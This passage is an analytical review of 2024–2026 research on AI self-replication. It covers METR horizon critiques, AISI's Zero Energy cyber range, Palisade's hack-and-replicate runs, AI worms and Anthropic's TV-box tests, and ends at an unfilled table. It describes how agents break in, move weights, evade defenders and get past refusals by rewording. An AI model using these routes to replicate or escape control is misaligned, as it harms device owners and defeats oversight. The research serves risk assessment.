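The human times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Those people would presumably have needed longer, so many tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either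 direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. This is expected, because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the trend itself could be wrong.

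The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR had assumed. A model therefore has to improve far less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The older part of METR's chart, where models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, probably overstates how fast they improved.

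### Beyond sixteen hours

METR can estimate a 50% horizon reliably from the curve only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Its set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and its estimated position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few results.

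In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This affects METR's earlier forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for rogue replication. METR could not distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one with the tasks of early 2026, so a later model could have passed 20 hours without METR being able to measure it.

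METR published its newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

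The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of coding problems by checking the answers automatically, but nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is worthwhile.

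An agent trying to survive without its owner would face many decisions of this kind, such as which way of earning money to try and when to give it up. Designing evaluations is very different from running a fraud, so METR's result is only indirect evidence that agents would decide badly. But it suggests that a horizon measured on coding tasks is a poor guide to how they would decide.

### Tidy tasks and real work

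METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but much real work has neither. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. An agent may write code that passes every automatic test but that no programmer would accept.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By this measure, OpenAI's agents still completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, half a year after METR had run out of 16-hour tasks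 for testing Mythos Preview.

The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Many people ask an agent on a Raspberry Pi to do something much like the monitoring tasks, watching a program and reporting on it, while launching a job on a large cluster is closer to what a replicating agent would have to do.

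The technology writer Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

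Part of that gap probably comes from how each side measures human time. METR times people who are new to a problem, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's systems well. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as METR's typical programmer. If that is right, the difference in timing could account for a factor of ten, and the agents would be worse at real work by a factor of three or four. That is still a big difference, but it equals about two doublings, or less than a year at the pace METR measured.

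The company figures also come from ordinary use, where researchers, unlike testers, aren't trying to bring out the model's best performance. They may write a hasty request and move on when the agent fails. Ordinary use is the better guide to what an agent might do by accident in someone's home. A determined criminal would put more effort into the prompts and the harness, and might get results closer to METR's.

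### An attack on a simulated network

The newest results are most striking in cybersecurity. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. In December 2026 it published results from a range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. A security company helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way into the network, so an agent had to find one itself.

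Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The agents received only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Agents in 2023 had given up or repeated themselves when a first approach failed.

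The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. Some of the usual Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

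The test's most important omission was a human security team. Automatic protection software ran on the network, but nobody monitored it, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. A real team might have noticed an early mistake and locked the agent out. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

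The limits AISI set on the test may also have worsened the models' results. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. A well-funded attacker could have all three, and could also choose a target with weaker protection than Zero Energy had.

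## Tests of the whole sequence: copying a model to another machine

A model that passes a separate test of every skill may still fail at the whole job, partly because small chances of failure accumulate over a long plan. The separate tests also start from prepared conditions. For example, an agent asked to install a model on a rented server has a working login, a clean machine and an empty transcript. An agent doing the whole job has to use whatever login it has found, on a machine its earlier commands may have damaged, with a transcript already full of failed attempts. AISI tested the parts separately in RepliBench and concluded that models succeeded at many of them but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

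Other researchers have tested the whole job in one run, beginning with an easy version of it.

### Copying without a break-in

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reports tests at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers gave two open-weight models a shell and told each to set up a second running copy of itself on the same computer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten, and neither model ever refused.

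The agent started in a folder that held its own harness and weights. The computer had eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models, enough to run two copies at once. The agent therefore didn't have to break into anything, find hardware or move files across a network. The researchers had earlier tried the same job between two computers on a local network, and a copy ended up running on the second one. They give no success rate for that version, and they moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

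Even this job could take more than 30 steps. In one run, the computer lacked the usual programs for checking whether a network port was free, so the agent wrote its own program and spent about seven rounds correcting it. Other runs failed because of basic mistakes. In three of Llama's attempts, the agent never worked out what copying itself would involve. It might overlook, for instance, that a copy needs a running model as well as a harness. Another agent suspected that its own model's server was blocking the copy and shut the server down, which ended the run.

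OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues used a similar method, but their improved harness made the model list what it didn't yet know and plan three steps ahead, which may explain part of the difference in results. A March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, and that the ability increased with general capability.

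The phrase "red line" in the 2024 paper's title overstates the result. Installing a second copy of software on a machine that already has the files and hardware is ordinary work for a coding agent. The 2023 definition of autonomous replication also required the agent to obtain its own computing power, which the Fudan researchers did not test. They did get a copy to survive a shutdown, but only after adding code that instructed the agent to replicate whenever someone tried to stop it.

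### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group based in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The study added the step of breaking into the other machine and drew on more than 1,000 runs.

Most runs used two sealed-off compartments on one server, each behaving like a separate computer. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other held a web application in which Palisade had planted a single, easy weakness. The agent knew the application's address but not the weakness. Palisade prompted it to break in, find a login for the underlying machine, and set up a working copy of the model and its harness there. The agent then worked without human help, and nobody defended the target.

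Palisade recorded eight milestones. Four were for breaking in: finding the application, obtaining a login, logging in, and gaining root access. The other four were for copying the model: finding its files, transferring the weights to the target, starting the program that serves the model, and getting a response from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy responded.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
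|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

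In the runs with Claude and GPT models, Palisade put the weights of a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, on the agent's machine and told the agent to install those. The agent had no weights of its own to copy, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep them on their own servers. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore how often Claude broke into a computer and left a working Qwen agent there. The Qwen agent was much less capable than Claude, since Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. To spread copies of Claude, an agent would first have to get Claude's weights off Anthropic's servers.

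All four Qwen models are open-weight, and three of them copied themselves. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy. Each name gives the model's size in billions of weights, so Qwen3.5-35B has 35 billion. The smallest model, with 27 billion, had the highest success rate of the four.

### Where the runs broke down

The open-weight models couldn't hold as long a transcript, so Palisade had the first agent break in and then launch a second agent, with a fresh transcript, to do the copying. The Claude and GPT agents did both parts themselves. The table counts the runs that reached each point, excluding refusals.

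| Point reached | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 47 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Found the application | 45 | 48 | 36 | 35 |
| Obtained a login | 34 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Logged in | 31 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Gained root | 30 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Launched the second agent | 15 | 27 | not used | not used |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 27 | 34 | 35 |
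| Got the weights onto the target | 9 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| Started serving the model | 9 | 16 | 12 | 34 |
| Received an answer | 9 | 16 | 12 | 29 |

Qwen3.5-122B gained root in 30 of its 47 runs. In 15 of those 30, the second agent never started. Three more runs ended before the second agent found the model's files, and another three before the weights reached the target. All nine runs that got the weights across produced a working copy. The step with the highest share of failures was the handover between the two agents, which neither a hacking test nor an installation test would include.

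Palisade says that once the second agent had started, most failures came from transcripts that grew too long or transfers that ran out of time, rather than from limits on the model's capability. These runs still failed, but a programmer can fix both problems in the harness without a better model. Palisade had not tuned its harnesses for this job, so someone who did would probably get more than 19%.

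Qwen3.6-27B failed to obtain a login in 20 of its 48 runs. Of the 28 runs that did obtain one, 27 got as far as copying the weights, and 11 of those then failed to start the model. Most of GPT-5.4's runs also failed at that step.

The older Claude and GPT models were already good at breaking in. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained root in all 36 of its runs, but it got the weights onto the target in only eight and a working copy in two. GPT-5 gained root in 45 of 47 runs but never got the copied model to start. Better hacking therefore explains almost none of the rise in the Claude models' success from 6% to 81% over nine months. The newer models were better at moving large files and getting unfamiliar software to run on a machine somebody else had set up.

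### What to do with the refusals

GPT-5.4 made 12 working copies, which is 33% of the 36 runs in which it attempted the task and 15% of all 82 runs. Palisade leaves refusals out of its headline figures. Including them lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate by an even larger proportion, from 19% to 7%.

The 33% estimates how often GPT-5.4 succeeds once it sets to work, which is what a capability evaluation is meant to measure. The 15% is how often a request in one of Palisade's wordings produced a working copy, counting the runs that GPT-5.4 refused. A determined criminal would end up nearer 33%, because a refused run stops before the slow copying stage and can quickly be retried with another wording.

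The refusals in this study also look too erratic to stop many people who want to get past them. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Palisade suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, was causing refusals, so it added a substitute target with a different name.

The small samples also make the success rates uncertain. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% range of roughly 20% to 50%, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, which gives about 22% to 47%. One could still be much better than the other, although Palisade writes that the small model "matches" GPT-5.4. The two models also ran in different harnesses, and Qwen had a second agent to help. The jump from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

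### Copies that make copies

Palisade tested whether the copies could copy themselves again. It saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, and used that copy to attack a new target with a different weakness. The copy succeeded in 10 of 114 runs, or 9%. The next generation succeeded in 6% of the 94 runs without a refusal, or about 1% of all 421 runs.

Copying a file of weights doesn't degrade it, so something else must explain why each generation appears a little worse than its parent. The copies gained root in 94% and 96% of the runs they didn't refuse, compared with 64% for the original, but they did worse at the copying that followed. Perhaps a machine set up by an agent is harder to work from than one set up by an engineer. The targets also differed, so these figures don't establish the cause.

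In most of those runs, Palisade's software launched each new generation. When the agents had to launch the next attacker themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

Palisade also ran one chain on ordinary rented machines, without the sealed-off compartments. It started Qwen3.6-27B once, with one prompt, on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when Palisade ended the experiment.

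One chain shows that this can happen but not how often it would. The model succeeded against the first target one time in three. If each of the three stages had that same chance, about one attempt in 27 would produce an unbroken chain. Palisade had also prepared all four machines, each with a GPU large enough for the model.

Palisade built a simulator to extrapolate from its results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator shows Opus making 13,000 copies in twelve hours, given an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the study. Palisade calls this an upper limit, not a realistic forecast.

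The number is also extremely sensitive to the success rate. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, one agent becomes about 13,000 in twelve hours (1.81¹⁶). At 9%, the rate of Qwen3.5-122B's first copy, it becomes about four (1.09¹⁶). The agents that Opus installed were Qwen agents, so the lower rate better predicts what they would do next, unless Opus kept directing all of them through Anthropic's servers.

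Low success rates matter less when the agents have plenty of time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran 15 week-long trials in which they released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, all with planted weaknesses. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one GPU, inside a purpose-built harness.

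Attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. But copies kept going back to the machines they had failed to take over, and by the end of the week the worm had taken over 23 of the 33 on average and was running on 20. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that had become public after the model was trained, by reading about them during the run.

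The week-long runs didn't test one of the hardest parts, installing a model on a new machine. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm copied only its harness. In a separate test, the worm made a full copy, including a working model, in 22 of 32 attempts. This is well above the rates for the Qwen models in Palisade's study, though the harness supplied much of the technical knowledge that a small model lacks.

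### The objection from soft targets

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in Palisade's study, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism. He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Palisade concedes most of this. Its targets had no software watching for intruders and no limit on repeated requests. Each application stored a login for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps. The agents also knew which address to attack. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that have a suitable GPU, are reachable from the internet and have a weakness the agent can exploit.

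The objection is a good reason not to treat 81% as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the improvement, because the older models also got into these easy targets and then failed at later steps. Breaking in may also be less of an obstacle now than it was in May 2026. Two later OpenAI models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately built a way into it. But that network was also unmonitored. A test of the whole sequence against people trying to stop the agent would answer O'Reilly's objection much better than another test against an undefended machine.

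### The objection from the size of the weights

O'Reilly also pointed out that an agent would have to send about 100 GB through a company's network for every machine it took over. For a skilled attacker, he said, that would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain".

He is right about the size of Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up about 119 GB. An ordinary worm can be a tiny fraction of that size. Copying the weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take at least 16 minutes at full speed. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it would need.

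The biggest models in Palisade's tests were not the best at copying themselves. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 27 GB at one byte per weight, or 54 GB at two. Qwen3.6-27B needed one GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, while Qwen3.5-122B needed two that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model therefore requires less data to be transferred and could fit on more machines. Monitoring software could still notice the transfer of a 27-billion-weight model, if someone has set it up to look.

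Some agents found that the model was publicly available and downloaded it to the target from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights from the machine they started on. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. A download from a well-known site looks less suspicious than a huge transfer between two of a company's own computers. But the same amount of data still arrives at the target, and a company can block the site on machines that don't need it.

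The need for a GPU rules out most computers, but it also steers an agent towards organisations that work with AI, where people routinely move large model files. Palisade makes this point and adds that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is unfair to defenders because the ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, including quiet ones, and an agent that takes over an expensive GPU is likely to disrupt someone's work well before then.

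The size of the weights matters less when an agent doesn't need a model on every machine. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. A copy on any other machine can send its prompts to one that has a model, so most infected machines never receive the weights. If defenders shut down one machine that serves the model, the copies switch to another, so the defenders have to find every machine that serves it.

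Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests on small devices went further and split a model into parts. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, objects in the article that this is "not full propagation". He expects a real network of this kind to put only a small coordinating program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

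## Tests on cheap devices and robots

Most hobbyists who put an agent on a Raspberry Pi run the model in somebody else's data centre. The wedding photo booth ran OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi 5 and sent its prompts to OpenAI. Much weaker boards can also run agents this way. Raspberry Pi also describes PicoClaw, a slimmed-down agent program, which produced a test web page on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W about 30 seconds after installation. That board's 512 MB of memory could hold at most about a billion weights at half a byte each, far fewer than the models people normally use as agents have.

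The part of such an agent that sits on the board is therefore tiny. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent like OpenClaw consists of a few text files and a standard open-source program that calls a model. It could copy itself by copying the text files, which is much easier than getting a leading model's weights out of a data centre. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and doesn't expect these agents to threaten human survival, but warns that the problem could grow quickly if the copies began to evolve.

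A copy of this kind still needs a model, and whoever supplies the model can cut off access. An agent that carried its own weights would avoid that weakness if it could find devices able to run them.

### Memory and speed

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the device that runs it. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, and users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

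| Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 26 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

The operating system also takes up memory, and so does the transcript, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in it. Agents build up long transcripts, so these results can take up a lot of memory. A 9-billion-weight model won't fit on a device with 4 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight. The largest Raspberry Pi 5, with 16 GB, could hold a 26-billion-weight model but would have only 3 GB left for everything else.

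A model that fits in a device's memory may still be too slow. To produce each token, the device has to read all the weights that token requires from memory. If its memory delivers 9 GB a second, it can read a 4.5 GB model twice a second, so it can't produce more than two tokens a second however fast its processor is.

Google's open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion of them for any one token, hence the "A4B" in its name. At 4 bits each, those 4 billion take up 2 GB, so the same device could produce at most four or five tokens a second, if it had room for the other 22 billion. Models like this need a lot of memory but comparatively little speed, which makes them a natural choice for a group of cheap devices working together.

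### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether a model could spread across ordinary internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Their Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, was published on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times, they chose such devices because these are widespread and usually poorly secured.

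The researchers bought off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory for about $55 each and divided the language model Gemma4-26B-A4B among 15 of them. Such a model passes each token through a series of calculations, called layers, in order. Each box held two layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a news site in Benin. The first box ran its layers and sent the result to the second, and so on to the fifteenth.

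The model worked, but it generated only 0.39 tokens a second. If an agent needed twenty commands of 50 tokens each to clear a full disk, the boxes would take about 43 minutes just to write the commands, and more time to read the results. A person could probably do the whole job sooner.

The arrangement is also fragile, because generating each token requires all 15 boxes. If each box is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Household devices lose power and Wi-Fi fairly often. Spare boxes would reduce the problem, but the group would need more devices.

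This was the only part of the study in which a model ran on real television boxes. It didn't involve any spreading, as the researchers divided up the model themselves. The test shows that $825 worth of very weak hardware can slowly run a fairly capable model.

### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

A separate experiment tested whether a small model could do the installation. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The types listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* range from a small Nvidia board for robotics projects, Apple computers and a gaming PC to Intel servers and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD that normally sit in data centres.

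The result is interesting because of the variety of devices. Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that malware has long been able to run on many kinds of device. The 2016 botnet Mirai, for example, infected both routers and cameras. But each new type of chip required human work, at least to recompile the program. An agent might do that work itself, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way".

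One installation on a cheap TV box would take Qwen3.5-9B an estimated 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B an estimated 71 to 150 hours. Anthropic calculated these times from the number of tokens the models needed and the speed of the boxes, rather than by timing installations on them. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma could write about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours, roughly the length of a novel.

The small models did better when they could leave notes for later copies. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first generation succeeded at the installation task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. That improvement would cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2, but 84% is the best later result and may not be typical.

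Nobody retrained the models between generations, so only the notes changed. Bailey doesn't count this as self-modification of the kind seen in malware that alters its own code and behaviour. He thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do that. The distinction seems reasonable, but an agent that keeps meeting the same obscure installation problem may need only a note about how an earlier copy solved it.

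### Eight simulated devices

Anthropic tested whether an agent could spread across eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices. It planted the agent on one of them, with instructions to find the others, move to them and set up a working model on each. The researchers deliberately left the machines open, so the agent didn't need a password.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, this result is compatible with a true rate of reaching all eight anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

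On each device, GLM-5.2 installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were far too small for it. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would fill the entire memory of 93 of the TV boxes. Like Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests, it left behind a different model that was much less able to continue the job.

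None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but according to Tom's Hardware they couldn't make meaningful use of this option. An agent that has lost track of what went wrong may not be able to describe its problem, so access to a better model doesn't necessarily help it recover.

This seems to conflict with *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which a model with 27 billion weights made working copies of itself in a third of its attempts. But that model ran on a data-centre GPU, and Palisade had prepared targets big enough to hold it. Anthropic's agents had an easier way in, but then had to get a model working on something resembling a cheap Android device. Models of this size may already be able to get a model running on a well-equipped server but not on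 a television box. The harnesses also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. Nolan quotes harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux. Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, their instructions told them to spread, and the machines required no login. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't support its headline.

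Kurtzer's criticism of the headline is right if the headline means that a small model has already spread by itself. His complaint about the instructions is weaker, because a capability evaluation is supposed to tell the model to try. The missing login matters more, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that it makes their result an upper limit on real-world success. It certainly made getting in easier, but the small models failed after getting in, and a better harness might improve that part.

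### The forecast for the end of 2026

According to Zhou and Freeman, in October 2026 no model was both capable enough to spread and small enough to run on the cheap devices. They expect this to change soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, the best model with 30 billion weights or fewer should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators could become possible soon afterwards.

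The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The researchers extended the trend in small models' scores until it reached GLM-5.2's. The index is a sensible guide to general ability, but a small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at a long installation job. Greater skill would also speed up work on the boxes only by reducing the number of tokens the model wasted on mistakes.

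Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027. He acknowledged that Anthropic might know more than he does about where research is heading. Bailey also thinks that self-replicating models will arrive, but he considers it completely uncertain what form they will take and what consequences they will have.

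By November 2026, no published test appeared to show a model with 30 billion weights or fewer completing Anthropic's sequence alone, and La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical. If a small model reached GLM-5.2's score before the end of the year, that would confirm only the first part of the forecast. Someone would still have to run the replication test on that model, preferably on real machines.

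Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis. Martin had some reason to be impatient, because a month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet within a year or sooner.

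Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious. She found it reasonable to consider autonomous spread after the incidents of the previous three months, but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. She said that nobody yet knows how likely it is, but that it is neither impossible nor certain. Her view is compatible with Martin's, because he was objecting to how urgent Anthropic made the problem sound, while she was defending the decision to study it.

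### What a slow fleet could do

Anthropic also estimated how much computing power such a replicator might gain if it worked. It based the estimate on Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android TV boxes. If each copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B ran across 15 boxes, a fleet that size could run about 133,000 copies. Together they would generate about 52,000 tokens a second, which Anthropic equates to the output of roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre GPU from 2022.

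Forty H100s fit into five ordinary AI servers. Someone who wanted computing power would do much better to rent it, and a rogue agent with two million TV boxes would still be poorly equipped to train a better version of itself. Geo News reports that Anthropic suggested replicators might go on to target processors in data centres. Those would give them far more computing power, but data centre owners are much more likely than TV box owners to notice an intruder.

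Botnets can do a lot of damage with very little computing power. In 2016, criminals used the Mirai botnet, which involved no AI, to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. They also attacked Dyn, one of the companies that direct internet users to the right website, and many people in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal and Twitter. Bailey expects AI botnets to do much the same things, but to change the costs for attackers and defenders.

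Sources disagree about how quickly a fleet could form. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years", even at the fastest estimate of 28 hours each. That figure is the combined work of all the copies, which would run at the same time. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days per doubling.

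The nine-week figure depends on the agents never running short of suitable devices and nobody removing any copies. Even that pace is extremely slow for malware, since a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Defenders would therefore have time to respond, and they could easily spot the traffic from copying several gigabytes of weights onto each device.

Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator spread over millions of homes has no central off switch. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, also worries that such a system would be hard to contain. But internet providers have cleaned up household botnets before. When they quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no warning.

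If infections disappear at a steady rate, losing 92% in 14 days means that their number halves about every 3.8 days, while losing 74% means that it halves every 7.2 days. A replicator population that would otherwise double every five days would therefore shrink if providers quarantined infected customers and grow if they did not.

That calculation depends on the provider recognising the infection and on cleaned devices not catching it again. A replicator could also grow faster than the five-day rate. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that would use ordinary code for routine work and call on a model only when something unexpected happened. This would avoid much of the delay, so defenders may face faster malware than the version Anthropic analysed.

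Changing the models is unlikely to help much. Canal told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to keep an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In work with the safety organisation FAR.AI, his company found that practically any method that turns up in a web search will remove a model's safeguards. The devices are easier to improve. Britain already bans easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected products, and Bailey recommends standard measures such as installing updates and isolating devices from one another.

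### A robot dog

A robot can do much more to its physical surroundings than a hijacked television box can. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes two rounds of tests in which Anthropic measured how well Claude could operate a commercially available robot dog.

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly assigned employees without robotics expertise to two teams and asked both to make a robot retrieve a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Beforehand, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 try the tasks alone, and it couldn't even work out how to connect to the robot.

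In the second round, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus had to connect to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It also had to write programs to steer the robot and recognise the ball. The researchers ran the tests three times.

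| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
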